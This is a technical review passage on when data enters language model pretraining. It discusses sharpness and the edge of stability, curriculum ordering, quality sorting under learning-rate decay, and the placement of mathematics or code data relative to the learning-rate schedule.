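Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a similarly small change to a language model's training data. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, four from each of eight random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. For each seed, they left one run unchanged. In each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak.

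By the end, the distance between a changed run and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The barrier between twins was 0.148 nats (the unit of the cross-entropy loss), or 3% of the 4.93 nats between seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the example moved the model within its valley rather than out of it. The barrier between twins is still not negligible, since it exceeds the rise in loss that Yano and colleagues saw when they pretrained their 8-billion model without learning rate decay. The experiment also inserted the example at only one step, so it cannot show whether inserting it earlier or later would have mattered more.

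Fifty steps after the insertion, the model predicted the inserted passage about 0.04 nats better than a model that had not seen it, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. Over the same period, the distance between the twins grew from almost nothing, and random characters moved the weights as far as fluent prose did. An early change can therefore have a large effect on where the weights end up without teaching the model anything lasting. This makes sensitivity to small disturbances a poor guide for choosing when to add data that the model should retain.

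A model that ends up in a different region is not necessarily better or worse. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model with different seeds had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

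In larger language models, later training can undo some of the differences in predictions that arise early between runs with different seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After a short initial phase, the models rapidly became more similar, then rapidly less similar, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did.

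### Curvature and the learning rate

The learning rate limits which regions a run can stay in. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction looks like $\frac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. A gradient step then gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,w_t.$$

If the curvature $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With $a=20$, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the signed distance from the minimum by $-0.8$ at each step, so the weights converge. A rate of 0.11 multiplies it by $-1.2$, so they diverge. In a network, the direction with the largest curvature reaches this limit first. This curvature is called the sharpness, and it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

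Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that sharpness rises early in training until the run is about to become unstable. They call this moment the break-even point. For random batches of $S$ examples from a set of $N$, the run is stable in the sharpest direction as long as

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+s^2\eta^2\,\frac{N-S}{S(N-1)}\le 1,$$

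where $\lambda$ is the sharpness and $s^2$ is the variance of the curvature across examples. With the whole dataset in each batch, the second term vanishes and the limit is $\lambda=2/\eta$. Smaller batches add noise, so the run reaches the break-even point at a lower sharpness.

In a small CIFAR-10 network, the highest sharpness was 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211 with 0.01, close to the full-batch limits of 20 and 200. The peak came early, near 60% training accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early learning rate determines how curved a region the run enters. But the runs differed in learning rate from the first step onwards, so the result could equally be due to the current learning rate at each step rather than the early one.

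Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, distinguished between these possibilities by changing the learning rate $\eta$ partway through training. They trained networks on the full dataset at every step, and sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. At step 6,000 of one run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit.

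So a high early learning rate keeps a run out of sharply curved regions only while the rate stays high. Raising the rate late can have a large effect, because a region that was stable at the old rate may be unstable at the new one, and the run then tends to move somewhere flatter. This may be part of the reason Pawlak's blurred networks recovered when he reset the learning rate. A small change in the rate should matter less when sharpness is well below the limit, because the limit is not then constraining it. These findings don't establish which timing gives the best accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues left open the link to performance on new examples, and later studies of sharpness and accuracy have had mixed results.

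### Measurements in larger models

Sharpness takes a lot of compute to measure, and according to *Taming Curvature* (2026), researchers had verified the theory only in models of up to about 25 million weights. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, use a measure that takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. They search for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next step would increase the loss, and define the critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$.

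In small GPT-style models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed level while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. The sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining as the learning rate fell. This fits the small-scale results, but because they only observed an existing run, they could not separate the effect of the learning rate from the effects of everything else that changed.

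Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 to 787 million weights in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions in which it curves downwards, and simulated training at several learning rates. If the simulation diverged at rates just above the one in use, they counted the run as being at the edge of stability.

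Most runs were at the edge for much of training, except when batches were small or the learning rate had fallen far enough. A run could return to the edge after a moderate cut, as its curvature rose, but after a large cut it stayed below the limit for the rest of the observed run. Very high peak learning rates took models beyond the edge and gave a higher final loss. At a peak of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only a tenth of the rate in use. In language models, too, how a change in learning rate affects curvature therefore depends on how close the run is to its limit at the time, not only on how early the change comes.

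### What a stable run can still change

In the branching design, both copies train on the same dataset with the same recipe, so stability shows only that a new data order will no longer send the run to a different region. New data or a new regulariser might still have an effect.

ResNet-20 became stable at step 2,000, or about epoch 5. Yet in experiments by Achille and colleagues, blur had to continue for 40 to 60 epochs to do lasting damage, and Golatkar and colleagues found that data augmentation helped about equally in any part of a 200-epoch run. Both groups used other networks, but the difference in timescale is large. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them did not have identical internal representations.

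Later data can take a model out of a region that seemed settled. Kalra and colleagues trained the pretrained OLMo-2 model on another billion tokens, varying the learning rate and the mix of mathematics and original pretraining data. They counted the model as leaving the pretrained region when a step on the new mix was large enough to increase the pretraining loss. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, improved most outside that region, with a high learning rate and little of the original data. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were best preserved inside it. Training with about 60% original data and a moderate learning rate gave a good compromise.

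## Ordering examples from easy to hard

Curriculum learning keeps the same training examples but changes their order, usually putting easy ones first. If the network trains on every example exactly once, the amount of training on each is the same in any order, which makes it easier to compare the effects of placing examples early or late. But reordering can also change which topics come late in training and which examples are used when the learning rate is low.

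### Difficulty scores and pacing

A curriculum has two parts. A difficulty score $s(x)$ ranks the examples, and a pacing function $g(t)$ sets how many of them are available at step $t$. With the examples numbered from easiest to hardest, each batch is a random draw from the pool

$$\{x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{g(t)}\}, \qquad s(x_1)\le s(x_2)\le\dots\le s(x_N),$$

and $g(t)$ grows until the pool contains all $N$ examples.

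Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the method its name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one experiment, a network first learned to distinguish squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all kinds. It classified new shapes better than a network that trained only on the more varied set.

When the pool of training examples grows from easy to hard, the network starts with fewer examples as well as easier ones. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compares thousands of orderings on standard image datasets. To separate the two effects, it tests pools that grow in random order as well as easy-first and hard-first. In standard training, curricula helped only marginally and random order did as well or better, so any benefit came from the growing pool. Easy-first order did help when training time was short or some labels were wrong,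 while hard-first order did not. Examples with wrong labels tend to look difficult, so easy-first order delays them.

Language models are usually trained in a single pass over noisy web text, which is closer to the conditions where curricula helped. In a single pass, pacing determines how many tokens come from each level of difficulty.

### Curricula in language models

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models on English web text, most of them with 0.5 billion weights and 10 billion tokens. Their six difficulty scores were compression ratio, lexical diversity, readability, document length, tokens per word, and perplexity (how unpredictable another language model finds the text). For paced curricula, they split the documents into $N=10$ groups and divided the budget of $T$ tokens among them:

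$$t_i=\frac{T}{N}\ \text{(linear)}, \qquad t_i=T\,\frac{i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}j^2}\ \text{(quadratic)}.$$

Quadratic pacing takes 0.3% of the tokens from the easiest group and 26% from the hardest, so it changes the composition of the data as well as the order. Either change, or both, may explain its best result, which was 1.6% above random order with the readability score.

Strict sorting helped mainly during the first 4 billion tokens, after which random order largely caught up. The effect lasted longer when the curriculum was used as a warm-up, with the model training on sorted data and then on new data in random order. With the warm-up data sorted by lexical diversity, average benchmark accuracy was up to 3.5% higher than with random order throughout. The gain was 2.0% for a model with 3 billion weights, and about 3.1% when the model with 0.5 billion weights continued training to 100 billion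 tokens. Zhang and colleagues repeated six of their settings with new data samples, but not the warm-up.

The 3.5% gain came from ending the sorted phase at its best checkpoint, before the model reached the hardest documents. A model that finished the phase gained 2.6%, so some of the benefit could come from skipping bad text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the documents that three sorted runs had used before their best checkpoints, shuffled them and trained new models on the result. These models beat the random baseline but not the sorted runs, so the order seems to help beyond the effect of filtering. The comparison somewhat favours the sorted runs, because the cut-off was the point where they performed best. The study did not hold the mix of topics fixed, and one of its difficulty scores is document length. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay cannot explain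 the results.

On small corpora, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, replaced human ideas of difficulty with a score based on training itself. They first trained a model in random order for ten epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. At checkpoint $t$, the influence of document $z$ is

$$\phi_t(z)=\hat g_t(z)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\hat g_t(z')\big],$$

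where $\hat g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that document, scaled to length 1. Typical documents score high because their gradients point the same way as most others, and outliers score low. New models then trained on documents sorted by these scores. The table gives average benchmark accuracy for a curriculum that puts low-influence documents first in each epoch, in a RoBERTa model with 126 million weights and a Llama model with 97 million.

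| Corpus of about 10 million words | RoBERTa, random order | RoBERTa, sorted | Llama, random order | Llama, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 46.6% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Equal words from each type of source | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, in documents of 100 words | 49.2% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

With equal document lengths, the gain fell by half for RoBERTa and almost disappeared for Llama, so length probably explains part of the effect. The random baseline for RoBERTa was also weak on the original mix. A hand-made order from child-directed speech to written English beat it by 11.8 points, more than the influence curriculum in the table. The largest gain, 12.4 points, came from discarding the less influential half of the documents in each epoch, which selects documents rather than ordering them.

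Ordering documents by ascending or descending influence worked about equally well. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from putting similar documents in the same batch. If so, these results support grouping similar documents but not an easy-to-hard order. The model saw every document in each epoch, so a document's place in the order had little effect on the learning rate at which the model saw it.

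In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) examined how the order of examples changes the course of training. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, word frequency, or the variety of verbs. At 1 billion weights, they tested only random order and verb variety.

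For the 14-million-parameter model, they summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics of its weights and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of several hidden states. Training runs with all four orders went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. The shared sequence is weaker evidence than it seems, because fitting one hidden Markov model to all the runs gives them the same states and transition probabilities by construction.

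They also measured the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B}_t=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}{\lVert G_t\rVert^2},$$

where $G_t$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of its estimates from random samples. A high value means that the estimates disagree a lot relative to the size of the gradient. Random order gave noisier gradients in models with 14 to 70 million weights. In models up to 160 million, it also led to a late surge in the concentration of the output layer on a few directions, and the loss got worse at about the same time. These differences were small by 410 million weights, so they are weak grounds for using such curricula in large models.

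Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one test of question grammar by about 9 points on average, but had no effect on it in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on a test of superlatives by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed the accuracy advantage it had late in training. Elgaar and Amiri fixed the sequence length at 2,048 tokens and used the same learning rate schedule for every order, but they could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of domain, because sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the code early and many of the web pages late.

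The report on the language model *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes sorting at a much larger scale. In a first training stage of 0.99 trillion tokens, the developers sorted general text by lexical complexity. They interleaved code and mathematics separately, because word statistics are a poor guide to their difficulty. In a controlled comparison, this order improved the loss on code and mathematics but worsened it on general text by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte. This result is hard to explain if easy documents prepare a model for harder ones of the same kind, because general text was what the developers had sorted.

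### Sorting by quality when the learning rate falls

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that curricula have worked less well than hoped partly because the best data arrive when the learning rate is lowest. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted by quality rather than difficulty, with the best documents last. A classifier scored quality by comparing the text with instruction data and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations. The learning rate peaked at 0.003, and the decaying schedules ended at 0.00001.

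| Learning rate | Random order | Best documents last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | +1.57 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise, since scores for the 3-billion-weight model mentioned earlier varied by up to half a point across three seeds. The pattern was clearer when Luo and colleagues swept the decay settings. Sorting's advantage in validation loss shrank as they lengthened the decay from nothing to 37% of the run, or lowered the final learning rate. However, the validation set was made up of the highest-scoring documents, which favours a model that has just trained on similar ones. The sweep is therefore better evidence about the effect of decay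 than about the overall value of sorting.

Under the cosine schedule, the first tenth of the run receives about 20% of the summed learning rate and the last tenth about 0.2%. Sorting documents from worst to best therefore gives the worst about a hundred times the weight of the best, by this rough measure. Random order spreads the sum evenly over good and bad documents. But the summed learning rate can't be the only factor, because putting the best documents first gives them the largest steps and still did worse than random order, with 47.63 under cosine and 45.79 at a constant rate. Later training probably overwrites some of what the model learns from the early documents.

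Luo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to decay the learning rate less, and a final rate of about a third of the peak worked best for sorted data. The second was to keep the rate constant and take a weighted average of the last six checkpoints. Averaging cancels some of the noise that decay would remove, without making the steps smaller. Averaging did not match ordinary decay when the data was in random order, so the advantage in the last row of the table depends on sorting. Combining averaging with moderate decay raised the average benchmark score by up to 1.64 points over random order with standard decay.

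The best remedy varied with the data and the quality score. On a less filtered web corpus, averaging at a constant learning rate gained 1.06 points over random order with standard decay, but only 0.42 when moderate decay was added. With a different quality score, averaging at a constant learning rate did slightly worse than sorting with standard decay, while averaging with moderate decay did 0.5 points better.

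A small mathematical model illustrates the trade-off. The weights have two coordinates, and the best solution is at the origin. There are $M$ data points, one for each step. In one coordinate, they move steadily closer to the solution as quality rises, starting from a distance of about $L$. In the other, they are random noise between $-L$ and $L$. The learning rate is constant at first and then falls as $1/k$ at step $k$ of a decay lasting $T_0$ steps, which makes the final weights roughly the average of the last $T_0$ data points. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss is

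$$L^2\left(\frac{T_0^2}{M^2}+\frac{1}{T_0}\right).$$

The first term comes from averaging in older, worse data and the second from the remaining noise. If the decay always takes 10% of the run, the first term stays the same however long the run is. The sum is smallest when $T_0$ grows in proportion to $M^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps in a run of a million, or 1%. The model assumes that the better the data, the closer they point to the solution, so it explains how decay can waste good data, but developers cannot use it to determine how long a real decay should be.

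Strong decay is common because it works well for shuffled data. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that linear decay to zero consistently beat other schedules in ordinary training when the peak learning rate was well chosen. A model of 610 million weights trained this way on 80 tokens per weight reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per weight with cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. Using such a schedule to compare a curriculum with random order therefore favours random order. Luo and colleagues suggest that this helps explain an earlier result by Wettig and colleagues, who gained 0.6% by putting the best documents last and 0.5% by putting them first. A noisy quality score could also explain that result.

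A decaying learning rate does not explain every weak result. Luo and colleagues list Zhang and colleagues' study among those that used a cosine schedule, but Zhang and colleagues report a fixed rate, and their strictly sorted runs still lost most of their early lead. Those runs ended on the hardest documents, some of which were probably noisy, whereas Luo and colleagues' runs ended on the best documents. The explanation also fits Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's image experiments less well, because once the training pool includes every example, later batches mix easy and hard ones.

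A poorly chosen learning rate can also make a curriculum look better than it is. Luo and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion weights on "folding", which splits the data into three parts and sorts each separately. Folding scored about 0.5 points higher than random order at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, but 0.4 points lower at 0.003, where all the models scored much higher. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002, close to the lower of these, so their gains might shrink at a higher rate.

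The gain from late curated data in the *Index SLM Technical Report* may come from using more of this data, whereas Luo and colleagues only reordered a fixed set. This could explain why the gain seems to contradict the −0.22 in the table. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that even with a fixed amount of special data, the best placement can reverse when a constant learning rate replaces a decaying one. A fair test of a curriculum therefore has to tune the learning rate schedule separately for each order. Luo and colleagues tuned the final learning rate for each order, and sorted data still performed better.

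## Moving a fixed amount of special data along a language-model run

Most developers of large language models divide pretraining into a few stages, rather than sorting individual documents, and save their best data for the last stage, when the learning rate is falling. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a model with 550 billion weights, gives a typical recipe. The data mix favoured variety for the first 15 trillion tokens and quality for the last 5 trillion, over which the learning rate fell from $2.5\times10^{-4}$ to a hundredth of that. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the share of German text rises from 7.2% to 15.3% when the decay begins. The developers reason that a falling learning rate best consolidates the most valuable tokens.

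*Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024) proposed raising the share of small, specialised datasets at the end of training, because their effect on hard benchmarks shows up only in large runs, which are expensive to repeat. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites this work as an inspiration for a second training stage that repeats the best 1 trillion of 10 trillion tokens. Average benchmark scores had levelled off in the first stage and rose again in the second.

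An improvement from adding good data at the end of training doesn't show that the end is the best place for it. For example, NVIDIA added questions about facts to the final 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. To learn whether the questions would have helped more at another point, NVIDIA would have had to repeat the training with the same questions placed there.

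### Ten placements and the re-evaluation curve

In their window sweep, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The code-rich mix contained 30% code from GitHub, and the general mix used for the rest of the run contained none.

They repeated the sweep under three learning rate schedules, all with a warm-up over the first 10% of steps. After the warm-up, the rate fell linearly to zero in the first schedule and to a tenth of the peak in the second. In the third, it stayed at the peak until 70% of the way through the run and then dropped at once to 1% of the peak. They measured success by the final loss on held-out text from the code-rich mix.

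Bergsma and colleagues also wanted to predict the best placement without training ten models. They introduced the training re-evaluation curve, which is the final model's loss on each training batch, plotted against the step at which the model trained on that batch:

$$R(t)=L_{B_t}(w_T).$$

An ordinary training curve plots $L_{B_t}(w_t)$, the loss on each batch with the weights at step $t$. The re-evaluation curve plots $L_{B_t}(w_T)$, which uses the final weights for every batch. All batches are drawn at random from the same mix, so differences in text difficulty don't explain the curve's shape, and a low value means that the final model still fits that batch better than unseen text. The loss on early batches tends to be only slightly lower than on unseen text, because later updates have overwritten their effect. The loss is also relatively high on batches that arrive when the learning rate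 is close to zero, because they hardly change the weights, so the curve's lowest point lies somewhere between these two periods.

Under all three schedules, the code-rich text worked best in the tenth of the run with the lowest re-evaluation loss. With linear decay to zero, this was the last tenth, although the re-evaluation loss rose again just before the end. With the sudden drop, the best placement was before the drop, with at least 30% of the run left. The ordinary training curve would have been misleading here, because the training loss fell fastest after the drop.

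Spreading the same 5 billion tokens evenly over the run beat every single-block placement except the best one under each schedule. Saving special data for a single block can therefore do worse than not scheduling it at all. The best placement also raised the loss on general text the most, because it removed general text from the point where the model would have retained it most. The curve thus shows when in the run a model best retains data of any kind, and a developer still has to decide which data to put there.

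The curve's values can be compared only within one schedule, because a lower re-evaluation loss under a different schedule did not reliably go with a lower loss on code. The curve therefore cannot be used to choose a schedule. Measuring the curve also requires a finished run, although Bergsma and colleagues can predict its shape in advance from the learning rate schedule, weight decay and amount of data.

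Bergsma and colleagues used such predictions to explain an odd result from Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. Meta had used practice problems for GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems, in the final phase of training. This helped the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase covered only 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell from $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero. The model could hardly have learned anything from so few updates of that size. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any of the published models to check their predictions.

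They tested the idea on their own larger model, which had 3.9 billion weights and had been trained on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate reaching zero by the end. They raised the rate again and continued for 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. Placing the mathematical data halfway through the continuation, near the lowest point of the re-evaluation curve, gave a lower loss on mathematical web text than placing it at the end. This held for all three peak learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as expected for data that made up 0.14% of all training. At the highest learning rate, even the better placement left the model worse than before the continuation. Inserting the same data about 97% of the way through the original run worked as well as the best continuation, which suggests that a developer who has the data in time need not restart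 training to use it.

### Starting earlier or mixing in more

A developer who obtains good data late might try to compensate by making it a larger share of each batch. Liu, Neubig and Xiong tested this by training models of 70 million and 160 million weights on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text. Depending on the run, code entered the mix after 12 to 105 billion tokens and made up 10% to 80% of it until the end. The team then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 samples of Python code and measured the loss on held-out code.

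The best share of code depended on when it was introduced. Starting early with 80% code gave the lowest loss of all the combinations, but when code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%. Raising the share did not compensate for a later start. Loss was higher with 20% code from 63 billion tokens than with 10% from 42 billion, and higher still with 30% from 84 billion. Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that there is a plasticity window, a period when the model can still adapt its internal representations to a new kind of data, and that a high share of unfamiliar data does harm after it closes.

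However, these runs differed in both the amount of code and the learning rate. The learning rate followed a cosine curve from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, and at 105 billion tokens it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak. The table shows how much code each combination delivered, calculated from the published settings. The last column weights each token by the learning rate at that moment, so a token at half the peak rate counts as half a token.

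| Start of code (billion tokens) | Share of code | Code tokens (billion) | Code tokens weighted by learning rate (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 93 | 47 |
| 42 | 10% | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 63 | 20% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| 84 | 30% | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| 105 | 80% | 18 | 0.65 |
| 105 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.08 |

A late start at a low learning rate could give poor results even if the model had lost none of its ability to learn. The 30% run saw about 1.5 times as many code tokens as the 10% run that began at 42 billion tokens and still did worse, which supports the plasticity window if only tokens are counted. But when tokens are weighted by the learning rate, the 30% run had only half as much code as the 10% run. The early 80% run had five times as many code tokens as the late 80% run, and about 70 times as much code by the weighted measure.

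A second comparison in the same study has the same problem. Liu, Neubig and Xiong compared mixing in 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards with switching completely to code at 83 billion. After fine-tuning, the 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.134 with the early mix, 2.219 with the late switch and 2.314 without any code. The late switch supplied about twice as many code tokens as the early mix, but only about half as many after weighting by the learning rate. In a similar mathematics test, switching completely at 105 billion tokens left the smaller model's loss at 1.383, compared with 1.384 without the switch. The learning rate was so low by then that the switch may have come too late to change much.

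The learning rate does not explain everything. Late in training, 80% code did harm, although it supplied eight times as much code as 10% did at the same learning rates. If late code only had a weak effect, 80% should have helped slightly more than 10%. The run that began at 63 billion tokens also did worse than the one that began at 42 billion, even though their weighted amounts of code were nearly equal. The weighted sum is only a rough measure, but the model's age or the loss of so much general text at once may also have mattered.

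### The same data under different learning rates

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) separates the two influences by holding the amount of special data fixed and changing the learning rate schedule. It reports more than 250 runs. In the main series, a model with 630 million weights first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. All later runs started from the resulting checkpoint and continued for 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text.

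A data schedule gives the share of special data in each batch as a function of time. The simplest kind begins with web text only and then switches to a fixed share $\gamma$ of mathematics. For mathematics to make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all the tokens in the continuation, the mixed phase must occupy the last $\alpha/\gamma$ of the steps. With $\alpha=10\%$ and a 10,000-step continuation, the developer can use pure mathematics for the last 1,000 steps, a 20% share for the last 5,000, or a 10% share throughout. All three use the same data and computation.

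The team tested these options with a learning rate that stayed constant, fell linearly over the entire continuation, or began to fall when mathematics entered. Each cell in the table gives the best share of mathematics and, in brackets, the final loss on held-out mathematical text.

| Mathematics in the continuation | Constant rate | Decay throughout | Decay from the start of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
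| 10% | 100% (1.542) | 20% (1.611) | 100% (1.539) |
| 25% | 100% (1.472) | 40% (1.502) | 100% (1.448) |
| 48% | 100% (1.422) | 70% (1.419) | 100% (1.383) |

When the learning rate decayed throughout, bringing the mathematics in earlier and mixing it with web text worked better than saving all of it for a final stage of pure mathematics. Changing only the learning rate, from decaying to constant, reversed this ranking. The effect was largest when mathematics was scarce. With decay throughout, loss differed by 0.068 between the best and worst shares for the 10% budget, but by only 0.007 for the 48% budget. When the team repeated six configurations with different examples or a different order, the results typically varied by 0.002 or less. This variation is too small to overturn the main reversals, but it leaves choices between neighbouring shares uncertain.

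Early mixing helps here mainly because it compensates for learning-rate decay that begins too soon. With a 10% or 25% budget, the best result with decay throughout was worse than the result of keeping the learning rate constant and putting the mathematics last, even though a constant rate has the disadvantage of ending training with large, noisy steps.

The next experiment fixed the data schedule and moved the start of the decay. These are the results when pure mathematics filled the last 1,000 of the 10,000 steps:

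| Steps covered by the decay | Final loss on mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 1.542 |
| Last 400 | 1.516 |
| Last 1,000 | 1.539 |
| Last 1,200 | 1.551 |
| All 10,000 | 1.679 |

The mathematics came at the same point in every one of these runs, but the losses differed by up to 0.163, more than twice the largest difference between shares under full decay. When the decay covered all 10,000 steps, the learning rate averaged only about 7% of its peak during the mathematics. A decay over the last 400 steps allowed large updates for the first 600 steps of mathematics and then reduced the noise.

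In all 19 series of this kind, the best decay began after the special data was introduced, and it covered the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model trained on that data. This lowered the loss by 0.009 to 0.066 compared with starting the decay when the data arrived.

The series included a second model with 3 billion weights, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its weights. When this model's run ended in pure mathematics, starting the decay as the data arrived was worse than not decaying. Replacing mathematics with Python code did not change the best decay length. But the exact best length is uncertain, because the tested lengths were far apart and two series tested only 20% and 40% besides the standard schedules.

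In some of these runs, the share of mathematics rose gradually from zero instead of jumping. Reaching the same final share with the same amount of data then takes twice as long. The best decay covered about half as large a fraction of that period, so it lasted about as many steps as with a sudden switch. The gradual rise did not consistently lower the loss, but in the mixture of experts it largely avoided a problem with the sudden switch, which overloaded a few experts for about 80 steps.

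These results suggest that recipes like Nemotron 3 Ultra's, which start the better data and the learning-rate decay together, should instead keep the learning rate high for a while after the new data arrives. The gain might be smaller for Nemotron, because NVIDIA's change of mix was much milder than a switch to pure mathematics, with web text falling only from about 49% to 38%. Developers also care about more than the loss on the special data. With a constant rate or a decay matched to the data, lowering the loss on mathematics usually raised it on general web text, and the experiments did not include benchmark tests.

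### Plasticity or learning rate

The three studies recommend different placements, but they also differ in how much special data the runs received and how the learning rate changed.

| Study | Model size | Amount of special data | Learning rate | Best placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | 610 million | Fixed | Linear decay to zero | Last tenth |
| | | Fixed | Sudden drop at 70% | Before the drop |
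| Liu, Neubig and Xiong | 70 and 160 million | Larger with an earlier start or a higher share | Cosine decay | Early, with a high share |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* | 630 million and 3 billion | Fixed | Constant | All at the end |
| | | Fixed | Linear decay throughout | Earlier, mixed with web text |

With a constant learning rate, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss, even though the 630-million-parameter model had already trained on 200 billion tokens. This suggests that models don't generally lose the ability to absorb new data as training goes on, because late placement should then fail even at a high learning rate. The sudden-drop experiment is also evidence against a window that closes early, because every placement used the same amount of code and the best one came in the later part of the high-rate phase.

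In the mixture-of-experts runs, the team started the same 4-billion-token continuation from checkpoints at 20, 30 and 40 billion tokens of pretraining. With a constant learning rate and pure mathematics at the end, the final loss on mathematics was 1.667, 1.641 and 1.618 respectively. A model that had lost plasticity might have done worse from the later checkpoints. The results show no sign that the continuation became less effective over this range, but they don't prove that plasticity stayed the same, because the longer-trained models also began with more general knowledge.

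The learning rate probably explains much of what Liu, Neubig and Xiong observed. Their mathematical sketch represents declining plasticity as a factor that makes later updates smaller, and a falling learning rate has the same effect. But their models may also have lost plasticity. Bergsma and colleagues found that the dip in the re-evaluation curve became shallower as tokens per weight increased, and they suggest reduced plasticity as one possible reason. By 105 billion tokens, Liu, Neubig and Xiong's models had seen about 650 and 1,500 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 320 for the 630-million model at the start of its continuation. Liu, Neubig and Xiong also measured the loss after fine-tuning, and early exposure may lower that loss in ways that a test at the end of pretraining would not detect.

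The constant-rate experiments do not cover early placement, either. The continuation took up less than the last tenth of training, so even the mathematics placed early in it came after 200 billion tokens. A decisive test would repeat the grid of start times and shares over a whole run with a constant learning rate and a fixed amount of code.

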